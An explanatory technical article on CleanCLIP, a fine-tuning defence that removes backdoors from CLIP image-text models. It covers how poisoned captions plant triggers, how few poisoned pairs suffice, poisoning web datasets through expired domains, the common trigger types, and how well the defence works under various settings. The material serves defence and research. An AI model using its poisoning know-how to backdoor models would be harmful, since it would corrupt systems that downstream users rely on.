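# Removing backdoors from CLIP by joint multimodal and unimodal fine-tuning (CleanCLIP)

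## How poisoned captions plant a backdoor in CLIP

CleanCLIP is a procedure for removing backdoors from CLIP, a widely used type of model that matches images with text. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data. The model behaves normally until an image contains a particular visual pattern, the trigger. It then assigns the image to a target class that the attacker chose, whatever else the image shows. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) proposed to weaken this rule by training the poisoned model a little longer on clean image-caption pairs. This training combines CLIP's ordinary loss with a second loss that matches each image and each caption to an altered copy of itself.

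### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors with the same number of entries, called embeddings. CLIP rescales each embedding to length one, so the inner product of an image embedding and a caption embedding equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

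In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the original CLIP models at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each image's caption took the place of a hand-assigned label.

The same two encoders can also classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An attacker who can move an image's embedding close enough to that of "a photo of a banana" can make the model classify the image as a banana.

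Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $u_j$ for the embedding of image $j$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of its caption. The multimodal loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_k/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_k\cdot v_j/\tau)}\right)
$$

The first sum runs over images, and each fraction in it is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image $j$ out of the $N$ captions in the batch. The second sum runs over captions, and each fraction is the probability that the model picks the right image for caption $j$ out of the $N$ images. Both halves of the loss fall when an image and its own caption move together or when mismatched images and captions move apart. The model learns the temperature $\tau$ during training, and a smaller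 $\tau$ makes a given gap in similarity count more. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07.

Nothing in this formula depends on whether a caption is true.

### What a poisoned pair does to the loss

Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a dog, adds the trigger and replaces the caption with "a photo of a banana". In a batch of two, the other pair is an ordinary beach photograph with an accurate caption. Early in training, the dog picture might have a similarity of 0.1 with the banana caption and 0.3 with the beach caption. At a temperature of 0.07, the model then gives the banana caption a probability of about 5%, and the picture contributes about 2.9 to the first sum of the loss (before averaging). If the two similarities were swapped, the probability would rise to about 95% and the contribution would drop below 0.06, so training adjusts the weights to raise the picture's similarity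 with the banana caption relative to the beach caption.

A model could fit a single pair like this by memorising the picture. But the attacker poisons a set of photographs picked at random, so they show dogs, kitchens and football matches, and share only the trigger. The model can lower the loss on all of them at once by moving the embedding of any image that contains the trigger towards the embeddings of the banana captions. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so this change hardly raises the loss on them.

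The model can also lower the loss by moving the caption embeddings and leaving the image embeddings where they are. Carlini and Terzis (2021) saw this as the main difference from attacks on ordinary classifiers, where the label is fixed and only the image representation can change. Their paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, was the first to show backdoor attacks on multimodal contrastive models such as CLIP. An attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder gains nothing if only the text encoder changes. Carlini and Terzis therefore drew the false captions from a variety of real captions in the dataset that contained the target word. They reasoned that it is simpler for the model to move the image embedding than to move the embeddings of many different sentences.

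The embeddings support this account. Bansal and colleagues added a trigger to 500 ImageNet photographs and compared each with its original. The two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 in a CLIP model trained on clean data, but about 0.19 in the poisoned model. (The paper gives these as distances of 0.4 and 1.62.) Carlini and Terzis measured the similarity between different photographs, which is normally around 0.1, and found that it rose to 0.78 when both carried the trigger. The trigger therefore moves images away from their originals and into a cluster of their own. Bansal and colleagues found that real banana photographs were outside this cluster, among the other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones. This is what one would expect if the training tied the trigger to the caption without requiring the images to resemble bananas.

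### How little poison it takes

In their 2023 experiments, Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of about three million captioned web images, with "banana" as the target class. Poisoning 75 pairs, or 0.0025% of the data, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.26%, meaning the model classified about 95 in 100 triggered images as bananas. The ASR rose to 98.1% with 300 poisoned pairs and 99.94% with 1,500.

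Carlini and Terzis had found the attack harder. On the same dataset, and also with a ResNet-50 image encoder, they got an ASR of about 50% from 300 poisoned pairs, with 32 models trained per setting. When they put the patch at random positions in only 75 images, the model hardly learned the backdoor, although Bansal and colleagues also used random positions. The two groups differed in the pattern on the patch, the captions, the optimiser, the batch size (1,024 against 128) and the number of passes over the data (30 against 64), and neither tested which of these mattered. The 95% also comes from a single model. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% with a poisoning rate of 0.01% on a ResNet-50, but used ten times as much poison to get 99.8% on a vision transformer. The exact ASR at 75 pairs is probably specific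 to one training recipe. The claim that a few hundred pairs in three million can be enough looks much safer. By comparison, Carlini and Terzis say that earlier label-preserving attacks on supervised classifiers needed about 1% of the training data.

It is not difficult for an attacker to get a few hundred pairs into a web dataset. These datasets are usually lists of links with captions, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that a dataset still links to and serve new images from them. The captions don't change, so this attacker would look for links whose captions already mention the target class.

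The attacker can also bypass the dataset and publish a model that already contains the backdoor, as in *BadCLIP++* (2026). Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this by fine-tuning OpenAI's public ResNet-50 model on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The model's ASR rose from 0% to 94.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%.

A backdoor may also form without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures in CC3M, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They then searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to that caption. The pattern they recovered worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images with their own CC3M model, and on 98.92% with a public model from the OpenCLIP project. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since an optimised pattern can also fool a model that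 has no backdoor, but a repeated picture and caption are the kind of data that the loss would turn into a backdoor.

### The standard test triggers

Four attacks recur in this literature. In the versions that Bansal and colleagues used, they look like this:

- BadNet is a small square of random noise at a random place in the image, covering about half a percent of its area. The name goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, whose road-sign classifier took a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a special sticker on it.
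- Blended is faint random noise over the whole image, mixed in at 20%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, are the source of this type of trigger.
- WaNet bends the image slightly and adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, designed the warp to escape notice, and people who inspected their images misjudged 28% of them, against less than 8% for older triggers. Bansal and colleagues set the warp outside the range that Nguyen and Tran described as almost invisible.
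- The label-consistent attack keeps the caption true. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wanted poisoned examples that would pass a human check. In the CLIP version the attacker puts a noise patch only on images whose captions already mention a banana.

With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the first three attacks gave an ASR above 99%, and the label-consistent attack gave 83.58%. The lower figure makes sense because most of those images presumably do show bananas, so the model can match them to their captions without using the patch.

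Triggers with the same name can have different patterns in different papers, so the name alone is not enough to compare them. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch rather than noise, and the "Blend" trigger used by Huang and colleagues was a picture of Hello Kitty.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that a poisoned model classifies correctly, measured zero-shot on ImageNet unless stated otherwise. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class.

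For example, a test set might contain 1,000 images, 10 of which show bananas, the target class. If the model classifies 190 of the 1,000 correctly without the trigger, its clean accuracy is 19%. The ASR counts only the other 990 images, with the trigger added, because "banana" is the correct label for the 10 bananas. If the model labels 943 of the 990 "banana", the ASR is 943/990, or about 95%. Excluding the target class hardly matters on ImageNet, where it is one of a thousand classes, but it would matter on a test set with ten.

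Attack success rate (ASR) counts only the triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. If cleaning reduces ASR to zero, the model no longer labels a triggered image of a dog as a banana, but it may still label it as a cat. Accuracy on triggered images is needed to show whether the model has recovered the right answer.

The clean accuracy of 19% is low because the model learned from only three million pairs, not because of the poison. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy in any of their poisoned models, so an ordinary accuracy check will not expose a poisoned model.

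### What the defender has and does not have

CleanCLIP is for someone who already has a suspect model. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence for the same situation, states the usual assumptions. The defender has the model and a small set of clean image-caption pairs, but does not have the poisoned data and does not know the trigger or the target class. In practice, the defender may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

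*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) deals with users who can query a model but cannot fine-tune it, because they have neither its weights nor any clean data.

Under these assumptions, a defender can measure clean accuracy before and after the repair, but cannot measure the ASR because nobody has identified the trigger. Researchers can report an ASR because they planted the trigger themselves.

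The clean pairs are also only assumed to be clean. Bansal and colleagues took 100,000 of them from their own copy of CC3M, which no attacker had touched as far as they knew. But CC3M is also where Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes, and at the rate they report, a random sample of that size would contain about 30. So few cakes should not prevent the removal of a banana backdoor, but they could well preserve a cake backdoor.

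Retraining from scratch would avoid the repair problem, but few defenders have the data and computing power to do it. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Public datasets shrink as links stop working, and Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours for each CC3M model, which a small laboratory can manage, but training OpenAI's largest ResNet version took 18 days on 592 GPUs, or about 256,000 GPU-hours.

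A defender who has the training data and can afford to retrain CLIP would plant the same backdoor again unless they first removed the poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M pairs whose embeddings looked most like outliers and retrained, which brought the attack success rate below 1% for most triggers. This is a real alternative to repairing the model for defenders who have the training set, but not for those who downloaded only the weights.

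## The combined loss, step by step

Each CleanCLIP training step begins with a random batch of $N$ clean image-caption pairs. The program makes one altered copy of every image and caption, encodes the originals and the copies, computes the losses, and adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower the total.

### Altering the images

Bansal and colleagues made the image copies with AutoAugment, a recipe of random edits included in the PyTorch software library. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues found the recipe by automated search (*AutoAugment*, 2018). They used a neural network to generate combinations of edits. For each combination, they trained a small classifier on images edited that way and used its accuracy on held-out images as the network's reward. The search for ImageNet took about 15,000 GPU-hours, but CleanCLIP users can apply the recipe without repeating the search.

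The search covered 16 operations, and the final ImageNet recipe contains ten of them:

- Equalize evens out the distribution of brightness values. AutoContrast stretches them until the darkest pixel is black and the lightest is white. Contrast, Color and Sharpness turn the property in their name up or down.
- Invert produces a negative of the image, and Solarize does the same only for pixels above a brightness threshold. Posterize stores each pixel with fewer bits, which leaves fewer distinct shades.
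- Rotate turns the image by up to 30 degrees, and ShearX slants it sideways.

The recipe groups these operations into 25 pairs, and AutoAugment picks one pair at random for each image. Each operation in a pair has its own strength and probability. For example, one pair posterizes the image with probability 0.4 and then rotates it with probability 0.6, so it leaves 24% of its images unchanged. Across all 25 pairs, the published probabilities leave about 15% of images unchanged.

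Only seven of the 25 pairs include a rotation or a shear, so most copies differ from their originals in colour and tone but keep every object in place. The recipe never crops or flips an image or covers part of it, although the search included Cutout, which greys out a random square.

Cubuk and colleagues published quite different recipes for other datasets. The one for photographs of house numbers relies much more on shearing and inverting. PyTorch uses the ImageNet recipe by default, so Bansal and colleagues presumably used that one.

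### Altering the captions

For the captions, Bansal and colleagues used EDA, short for "easy data augmentation". Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, designed it to produce extra training sentences for text classifiers. It consists of four operations, and it applies only one of them, picked at random, to each sentence. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much of the sentence changes. Wei and Zou recommend $\alpha = 0.1$ for all but small datasets, which means one changed word in a caption of ten. For the caption "a brown dog runs along a sandy beach at sunset", the four operations might give:

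- Synonym replacement: "a brown dog runs along a sandy beach at sundown". The synonyms come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and the operation skips function words such as "a" and "at".
- Random insertion: "a brown dog runs sundown along a sandy beach at sunset". The new word is a synonym of some word in the caption, but its position is random.
- Random swap: "a beach dog runs along a sandy brown at sunset".
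- Random deletion: "a brown runs along a sandy beach at sunset". This operation removes each word with probability $\alpha$, so about 35% of ten-word captions would keep all their words.

In their slides, Bansal and colleagues illustrate the method with "A dog wearing sunglasses" and "A dog wearing shades". This pair shows only synonym replacement, so it makes the text edits look milder than they are. The other operations can produce ungrammatical captions, and deletion can remove the word that names the main object.

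Wei and Zou checked whether edited sentences keep their meaning. They trained a classifier to tell pros from cons in short opinion texts, fed it original and edited sentences, and found that the edited ones were close to their originals in the classifier's last layer. This is weaker evidence for captions than for opinions, because a sentence can still read as a complaint after losing its main noun, but a caption no longer describes the picture.

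### The unimodal loss

The image encoder now processes the $N$ original images and their $N$ copies, and the text encoder does the same with the captions. As before, $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of image $j$ and its caption. Write $\tilde{u}_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ for the embeddings of their altered copies, also rescaled to length one. The unimodal loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot \tilde{u}_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot \tilde{u}_k/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_j\cdot \tilde{v}_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(v_j\cdot \tilde{v}_k/\tau)}\right)
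$$

The first sum is the image half. Each fraction in it is the probability that the model matches image $j$ to the right copy among the $N$ image copies in the batch. The second sum, the text half, does the same for captions.

The total that training lowers is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the multimodal loss on the original pairs and $\lambda_2$ is the unimodal weight. Both weights are 1 by default. The altered copies enter only through the unimodal loss, so the model never has to match an edited image with an edited caption.

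All four sums in the total loss have the same form. Each compares one embedding, called the anchor, with $N$ candidates. The loss pulls one candidate, the positive, towards the anchor and pushes the other $N-1$, the negatives, away from it.

| Term | Anchor | Positive | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal, image to text | an image | its own caption | the other captions |
| Multimodal, text to image | a caption | its own image | the other images |
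| Unimodal, image half | an image | its own altered copy | the altered copies of the other images |
| Unimodal, text half | a caption | its own altered copy | the altered copies of the other captions |

A negative is anything from a different pair. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs, the image half pushes each away from the other's copy, even though both show dogs.

The multimodal loss matches images to texts and texts to images, but the unimodal loss only matches each original to its augmented copy, not the copy back to the original. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) give the same one-way formula in their later tests of CleanCLIP, in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*. Many implementations of contrastive losses add the reverse direction by default, so anyone reusing existing code to reproduce the published results should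 check whether it does.

### A batch of two

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a batch contains a clean photograph of a dog and a clean photograph of a beach. The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.8 with its own copy and 0.6 with the copy of the beach. At a temperature of 0.1, it contributes

$$
-\log\frac{e^{0.8/0.1}}{e^{0.8/0.1}+e^{0.6/0.1}} = \log\left(1+e^{-2}\right) \approx 0.127
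$$

to the image half, before averaging. Only the gap between the two similarities matters, divided by the temperature. If training widens the gap, the contribution shrinks, as the second row below shows. The last two rows use a temperature of 0.01.

| Similarity to own copy | Similarity to other copy | Temperature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
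| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 20 |

The lower temperature is the realistic one for public CLIP models. Radford and colleagues let the temperature fall during training but kept it from going below 0.01, because lower values made training unstable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that every trained CLIP model in its study ended at exactly 0.01, and that most work on fine-tuning CLIP starts from that value. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) also gives 0.01 as the final value. The small models that Bansal and colleagues trained on three million pairs may have ended at a different temperature.

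At a temperature of 0.01, the dog photograph in the third row contributes almost nothing to the loss. The slope of its term, which determines how strongly training pulls the photograph towards its copy, also falls, from about 1.2 at a temperature of 0.1 to about 0.0000002. Raising the unimodal weight, even to 8, would not help here, because the term and its slope would still be close to zero.

The loss does not vanish for every image, however. In a batch of 64 pairs, each image has 63 negatives. If the negatives' copies are each only 0.05 less similar to the image than its own copy is, the image's contribution at a temperature of 0.01 is about 0.35. The contribution is far larger when an edit changes an image so much that another image's copy matches it better, as in the last row. Inverting or heavily solarizing an image might do this. At a low temperature, the unimodal loss therefore comes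 almost entirely from near-ties and mismatches. Their number depends on the model and the edits, so logging the unimodal loss separately during a run is useful. If it starts near zero, the procedure is close to plain fine-tuning.

Raising the temperature would let more images affect the loss, but the formulas use the same $\tau$ in both losses. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* tried starting temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0 when continuing to train CLIP models on new data, and the higher values made the models learn and retain less. Using a separate, higher temperature for the unimodal loss would avoid this conflict but would change the published method.

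### Updating the encoders

The image half of the unimodal loss uses no captions, so it changes only the image encoder, and the text half changes only the text encoder. Only the multimodal loss compares images with captions, so it changes both encoders.

The unimodal loss alone cannot keep images aligned with their captions. If the image encoder applied the same rotation to all its embeddings, the similarity between any two images would stay the same, and so would the unimodal loss. But the images would no longer line up with their captions, and zero-shot classification would fail. The multimodal loss prevents this because it rises when image embeddings move away from the embeddings of their own captions.

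### Why this might weaken a backdoor

The poisoned model learned to link the trigger with the target class through a loss that compares images with captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that also training each encoder independently on its own kind of data could break this link. False captions had pulled the triggered images together, but the image half of the added training uses no captions and groups each image with an edited copy of itself. The image and its copy share mostly their visible content. An encoder that relies more on this content should, on this view, rely less on the trigger.

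This argument has a gap. The clean batch never contains the trigger, so no term in either loss measures what the model does with a triggered image. Two models that treat clean images identically would have the same loss, even if only one had a backdoor. The backdoor can therefore weaken only as a side effect, when weights that change to fit clean images also process the trigger. If the encoder detected the trigger with weights that play no part in processing clean images, lowering the loss would not require changing them. The formula cannot settle whether the paper's explanation holds, so experiments are needed to test it.

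Adding triggered images to the batch without knowing the trigger would not help. If an image had a noise patch in the corner, its augmented copy would usually have a similar patch there, so the image half of the unimodal loss would pull together two images that both contain the patch.

### Similar losses in pretraining

Researchers added a unimodal loss to CLIP before CleanCLIP, originally to improve accuracy. *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) trained models from scratch with CLIP's loss plus a contrastive loss on images. With 15 million training pairs, the added loss raised the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 37.6% to 42.8%. On CC3M, the dataset used in most of the CleanCLIP experiments, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 23.0%.

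SLIP's extra loss differs from CleanCLIP's in several ways. It applies only to images and has its own temperature. It compares two altered copies of each image with each other, whereas CleanCLIP compares the original with one altered copy. SLIP makes its copies by cropping and flipping the image as well as changing its colours and blurring it.

The largest difference is probably in which embeddings the unimodal loss acts on. Mu and colleagues passed the image encoder's output through a small additional network and computed the unimodal loss on the result, so the loss did not act directly on the embeddings that CLIP compares with captions. In CleanCLIP, both losses act on the same embeddings. The unimodal loss therefore acts more directly on the vectors that determine the zero-shot label, which is where the backdoor takes effect, but the two losses can also pull the same vector in different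 directions.

The image half of CleanCLIP does not need captions, so a defender with few clean captions could try running it on a larger set of clean, uncaptioned images. Mu and colleagues computed the image loss on 15 million images that did not overlap with the captioned ones, and the accuracy was practically the same (42.7%). However, they tested this only for accuracy and only on clean models.

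Researchers disagree about where the accuracy gain comes from. When Mu and colleagues trained CLIP on SLIP's altered images without the extra loss, accuracy fell slightly, to 36.3%, which suggests that the loss mattered. But *Improved baselines for vision-language pretraining* found that altering both images and captions was enough to recover most of the gain from earlier methods, and that its own added losses no longer helped under a stronger training recipe. The same question applies to CleanCLIP, which introduces the altered copies and the new loss together. Fine-tuning on altered pairs with only the standard CLIP loss would be a natural control.

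Verma and colleagues found that CleanCLIP works much less well on models that learned their backdoor while training with a unimodal loss, as in SLIP. They name DeCLIP and UniCLIP as other pretraining methods that add such losses, so a defender may download a model of this kind.

### The cost of the extra copies

Each CleanCLIP step sends twice as many images and captions through the encoders as plain fine-tuning does at the same batch size. This should roughly double the computation and memory per step, since nearly all the computation happens in the encoders. The two additional tables of similarities are tiny, with 4,096 entries each for a batch of 64. If memory runs out, a smaller batch would help, but it would leave each image with fewer negatives.

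SLIP gives a rough idea of the extra memory and training time. It processes three versions of each image, and Mu and colleagues report that it stores about three times as many activations (intermediate results kept in memory during training). Training time rose by much less, from 22.3 to 30.5 hours on 64 GPUs.

The repair's overhead is small in absolute terms. Bansal and colleagues trained each poisoned model for 64 passes over three million images, which took about 192 million image encodings. Fine-tuning for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs, with a copy of each image, takes two million encodings, about 1% as many.

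## Running the fine-tuning and checking the result

Bansal and colleagues published defaults for every CleanCLIP setting, so starting a run is easy. Checking whether it worked is harder, because a defender cannot measure the attack success rate of an unknown trigger.

### The default run

Bansal and colleagues do not explain most of their values, so the reasons below come mainly from general practice in fine-tuning.

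1. Load the poisoned model and leave the weights of both encoders free to change. Freezing one encoder would switch off its half of the unimodal loss.
2. Take 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, ideally of the kind the model saw in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues used pairs from CC3M, 3.3% of the full set. Familiar data should disturb the model's other abilities least.
3. Give the multimodal and unimodal losses a weight of 1 each.
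4. Use AdamW with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. AdamW is an optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the weights, and the learning rate scales those changes. The same models had a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining, 50 times higher. The lower rate protects what the model already knows.
5. Raise the learning rate from zero to its peak over the first 50 updates, then lower it along a cosine curve. AdamW sizes its steps from running averages of past slopes, which are unreliable at the very start. The slow decline afterwards lets the weights settle.
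6. Train for 10 epochs (passes over the clean pairs) in batches of 64. Save a copy of the model after each epoch, so that an earlier version is available if accuracy falls.

An epoch takes about 1,560 updates at this batch size, and the whole run about 15,600.

### Settings for other models

For OpenAI's public ResNet-50 model, trained on 400 million pairs, Bansal and colleagues used 250,000 clean pairs and cut the learning rate to $10^{-6}$. They do not state the number of epochs. A lower rate makes sense here because CC3M is much smaller than the model's original training set, and large updates on CC3M can overwrite abilities that it doesn't cover.

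Later papers used somewhat different settings:

| Experiment | Poisoned model | Clean pairs | Epochs | Batch | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, default | ResNet-50 trained on CC3M | 100,000 | 10 | 64 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Bansal and colleagues, public model | OpenAI's ResNet-50 | 250,000 | not stated | not stated | $10^{-6}$ |
| Verma and colleagues | several, trained on 3 or 6 million pairs or adapted from OpenAI's | 100,000 | 20 | 128 | searched for each model |
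| *BadCLIP++* | OpenAI's ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 10 | 64 | $4.5\times10^{-6}$ |

Verma and colleagues doubled both the epochs and the batch size, so their runs had the same number of updates as the default.

Two of these experiments are similar enough to compare. Bansal and colleagues and *BadCLIP++* both started from OpenAI's ResNet-50 and planted a BadNet trigger with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. Both ended with an ASR of about 17% after CleanCLIP, but clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first experiment (from 58.4% to 57%) and by 5 points in the second (from 58.7% to 53.7%). The first experiment's lower learning rate, larger clean set or both may explain its smaller drop. These are single runs, but they favour a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 250,000 clean pairs as the starting point for a strong model.

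*BadCLIP++* also applied its cleaning recipes to the unpoisoned public model. CleanCLIP lowered the model's clean accuracy from 59.7% to 55.4%, and plain fine-tuning lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The drop therefore seems to come almost entirely from further training on these pairs at this learning rate, rather than from the unimodal loss. A defender who cleans a harmless model as a precaution can lose about four points of accuracy without any benefit.

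The best learning rate varies a lot between models. Verma and colleagues tried 13 values from $10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-3}$ on their CC3M models, and 69 values from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ on a public model that they had poisoned by fine-tuning with the multimodal loss. They picked the run and epoch with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 5%. Because they used the ASR to make this choice, a defender who can't measure it should expect worse results.

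### How many clean pairs

Bansal and colleagues repeated the cleaning of their CC3M models with smaller clean sets. The table gives the remaining ASR for each attack, in percent.

| Clean pairs | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.0 | 5.9 | 0.16 | 27.5 |
| 50,000 | 50.3 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 20.3 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 11.1 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 18% and 19% throughout, so it did not indicate which runs had failed. Removing the two attacks that use a noise patch took the most data. Blended and WaNet, which change the whole image, were nearly gone after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs.

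The number of updates probably matters here as well as the number of pairs. If all the runs lasted 10 epochs, the run on 10,000 pairs had a tenth as many updates as the run on 100,000. A defender with few clean pairs could compensate by training for more epochs, but this experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

The BadNet column is also oddly uneven. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 pairs lowered the ASR by less than three points, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 lowered it by 40. With one run per cell, it is hard to tell whether there is a real threshold between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. The Blended ASR for 100,000 pairs is 7.2% in this table but 9.8% in the paper's main results, although the clean accuracy is identical in both places. Differences of two or three points between settings are therefore weak evidence.

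### Where the clean pairs come from

A defender may not have any of the pretraining data. Bansal and colleagues therefore also cleaned their CC3M models with 100,000 image-caption pairs from either MSCOCO, which contains everyday photographs, or SBU Captions, which contains photographs from the web.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after MSCOCO | ASR after SBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
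| Blended | 99.5% | 0% | 19.7% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% | 6.0% | 0.04% |
| Average | 95.5% | 9.8% | 6.9% |

Both sources removed most of the backdoor on average, but clean accuracy dropped from about 19% to 15%. Bansal and colleagues put this down to the difference between the new captions and those in CC3M. That may be part of it, but they also changed the settings. These runs used a unimodal weight of 8 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, the same rate as in pretraining and 50 times the default. They did not report a CC3M run with these settings, so the effect of the data remains unclear. I would suspect the learning rate first, since a weight of 8 barely affected accuracy in their other tests. (The paper is also inconsistent about the length of these runs, giving 10 epochs in the text and 5 in the table's caption.)

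### Poison in the clean set

CleanCLIP is very sensitive to poisoned pairs left in the cleaning data. Verma and colleagues put 5 or 10 of them into a cleaning set of 100,000. Even 10 gave the set only a fifth of the poison rate in the pretraining data. With 5, the best models that kept their original accuracy still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 30 to 50%. These models had been pretrained with the multimodal loss alone, which makes the backdoor easier for CleanCLIP to remove. When pretraining had also included a unimodal loss, no cleaned CC3M model had an ASR below 90%.

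Five poisoned pairs are enough to affect the result because fine-tuning still uses the multimodal loss, through which the model learned the backdoor. Over 20 epochs, the model is trained on a poisoned pair 100 times, and no pair in the set trains it on the opposite association.

Fine-tuning pairs from the pretraining set suit the model best, but some may be the attacker's. A separate source is safer if the attacker is unlikely to have reached it, though the model may lose some accuracy.

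Screening the pairs with another CLIP model helps only partly. As part of a different defence, Bansal and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to find the 10,000 CC3M pairs whose images and captions matched worst. This caught 65% of the BadNet pairs and 54% of the Blended pairs, but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs, because their captions are true. At the BadNet rate, a screen would leave one or two of five poisoned pairs in the cleaning set. Verma and colleagues did not test whether so few are harmless.

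### Setting the unimodal weight

Bansal and colleagues tried unimodal weights of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 when cleaning a model that had a Blended backdoor. They kept the multimodal weight at 1 and all other settings at their defaults. The ASR fell with each increase, and clean accuracy barely changed. They recommend a higher unimodal weight to defenders who have little clean data.

Training with the unimodal loss alone reduced clean accuracy on the same attack to 11%, so at some unimodal weight above 8 the multimodal loss presumably becomes too weak to keep images aligned with their captions. The sweep also covers only one trigger, made of faint random noise, so it does not show that a higher weight helps against striped or text triggers.

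The evidence for BadNet is harder to interpret because the paper gives two different unimodal weights for the same experiment, which varied the number of pretraining pairs while keeping 1,500 of them poisoned. Bansal and colleagues first say they used the settings of the previous experiment, which had a unimodal weight of 8, but a few lines later they say the weight was 1. They add that raising it to 8 cut the ASR from 24.6% to 14% for the model with 500,000 pretraining pairs.

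The table appears to mix the two weights. Its figure for three million pairs, 7.7%, matches the previous experiment at weight 8, while the default run at weight 1 gave 10.5%. If so, a weight of 8 lowered the BadNet ASR in both cases, from about 25% to 14% with the smaller pretraining set and from 10.5% to 7.7% with the larger one. This agrees with the Blended sweep. A weight above 1 therefore seems like an easy change worth trying, as long as the defender monitors clean accuracy.

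### When to stop

Verma and colleagues fine-tuned models trained on six million pairs, using three learning rates for each model, and measured clean accuracy and ASR after every epoch. When a model had been pretrained with the multimodal loss alone, both measures changed smoothly and all three runs ended with high accuracy and low ASR. For such a model, they advise fine-tuning for as long as resources allow and keeping the final version.

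The results were erratic when pretraining had combined the multimodal and unimodal losses. The best model appeared partway through each run, and further training could lower the accuracy and raise the attack success rate again. A defender would notice the falling accuracy but not the rising attack success rate, and so could not identify the best epoch.

The first step is therefore to find out how the model was pretrained. Its documentation may name the method, such as SLIP or DeCLIP. If pretraining included a unimodal loss, running the cleaning for longer does not solve the problem. Verma and colleagues extended the cleaning to 100 epochs, doubled the clean data and raised the unimodal weight to as much as 8, but none of these changes removed the backdoor while preserving accuracy.

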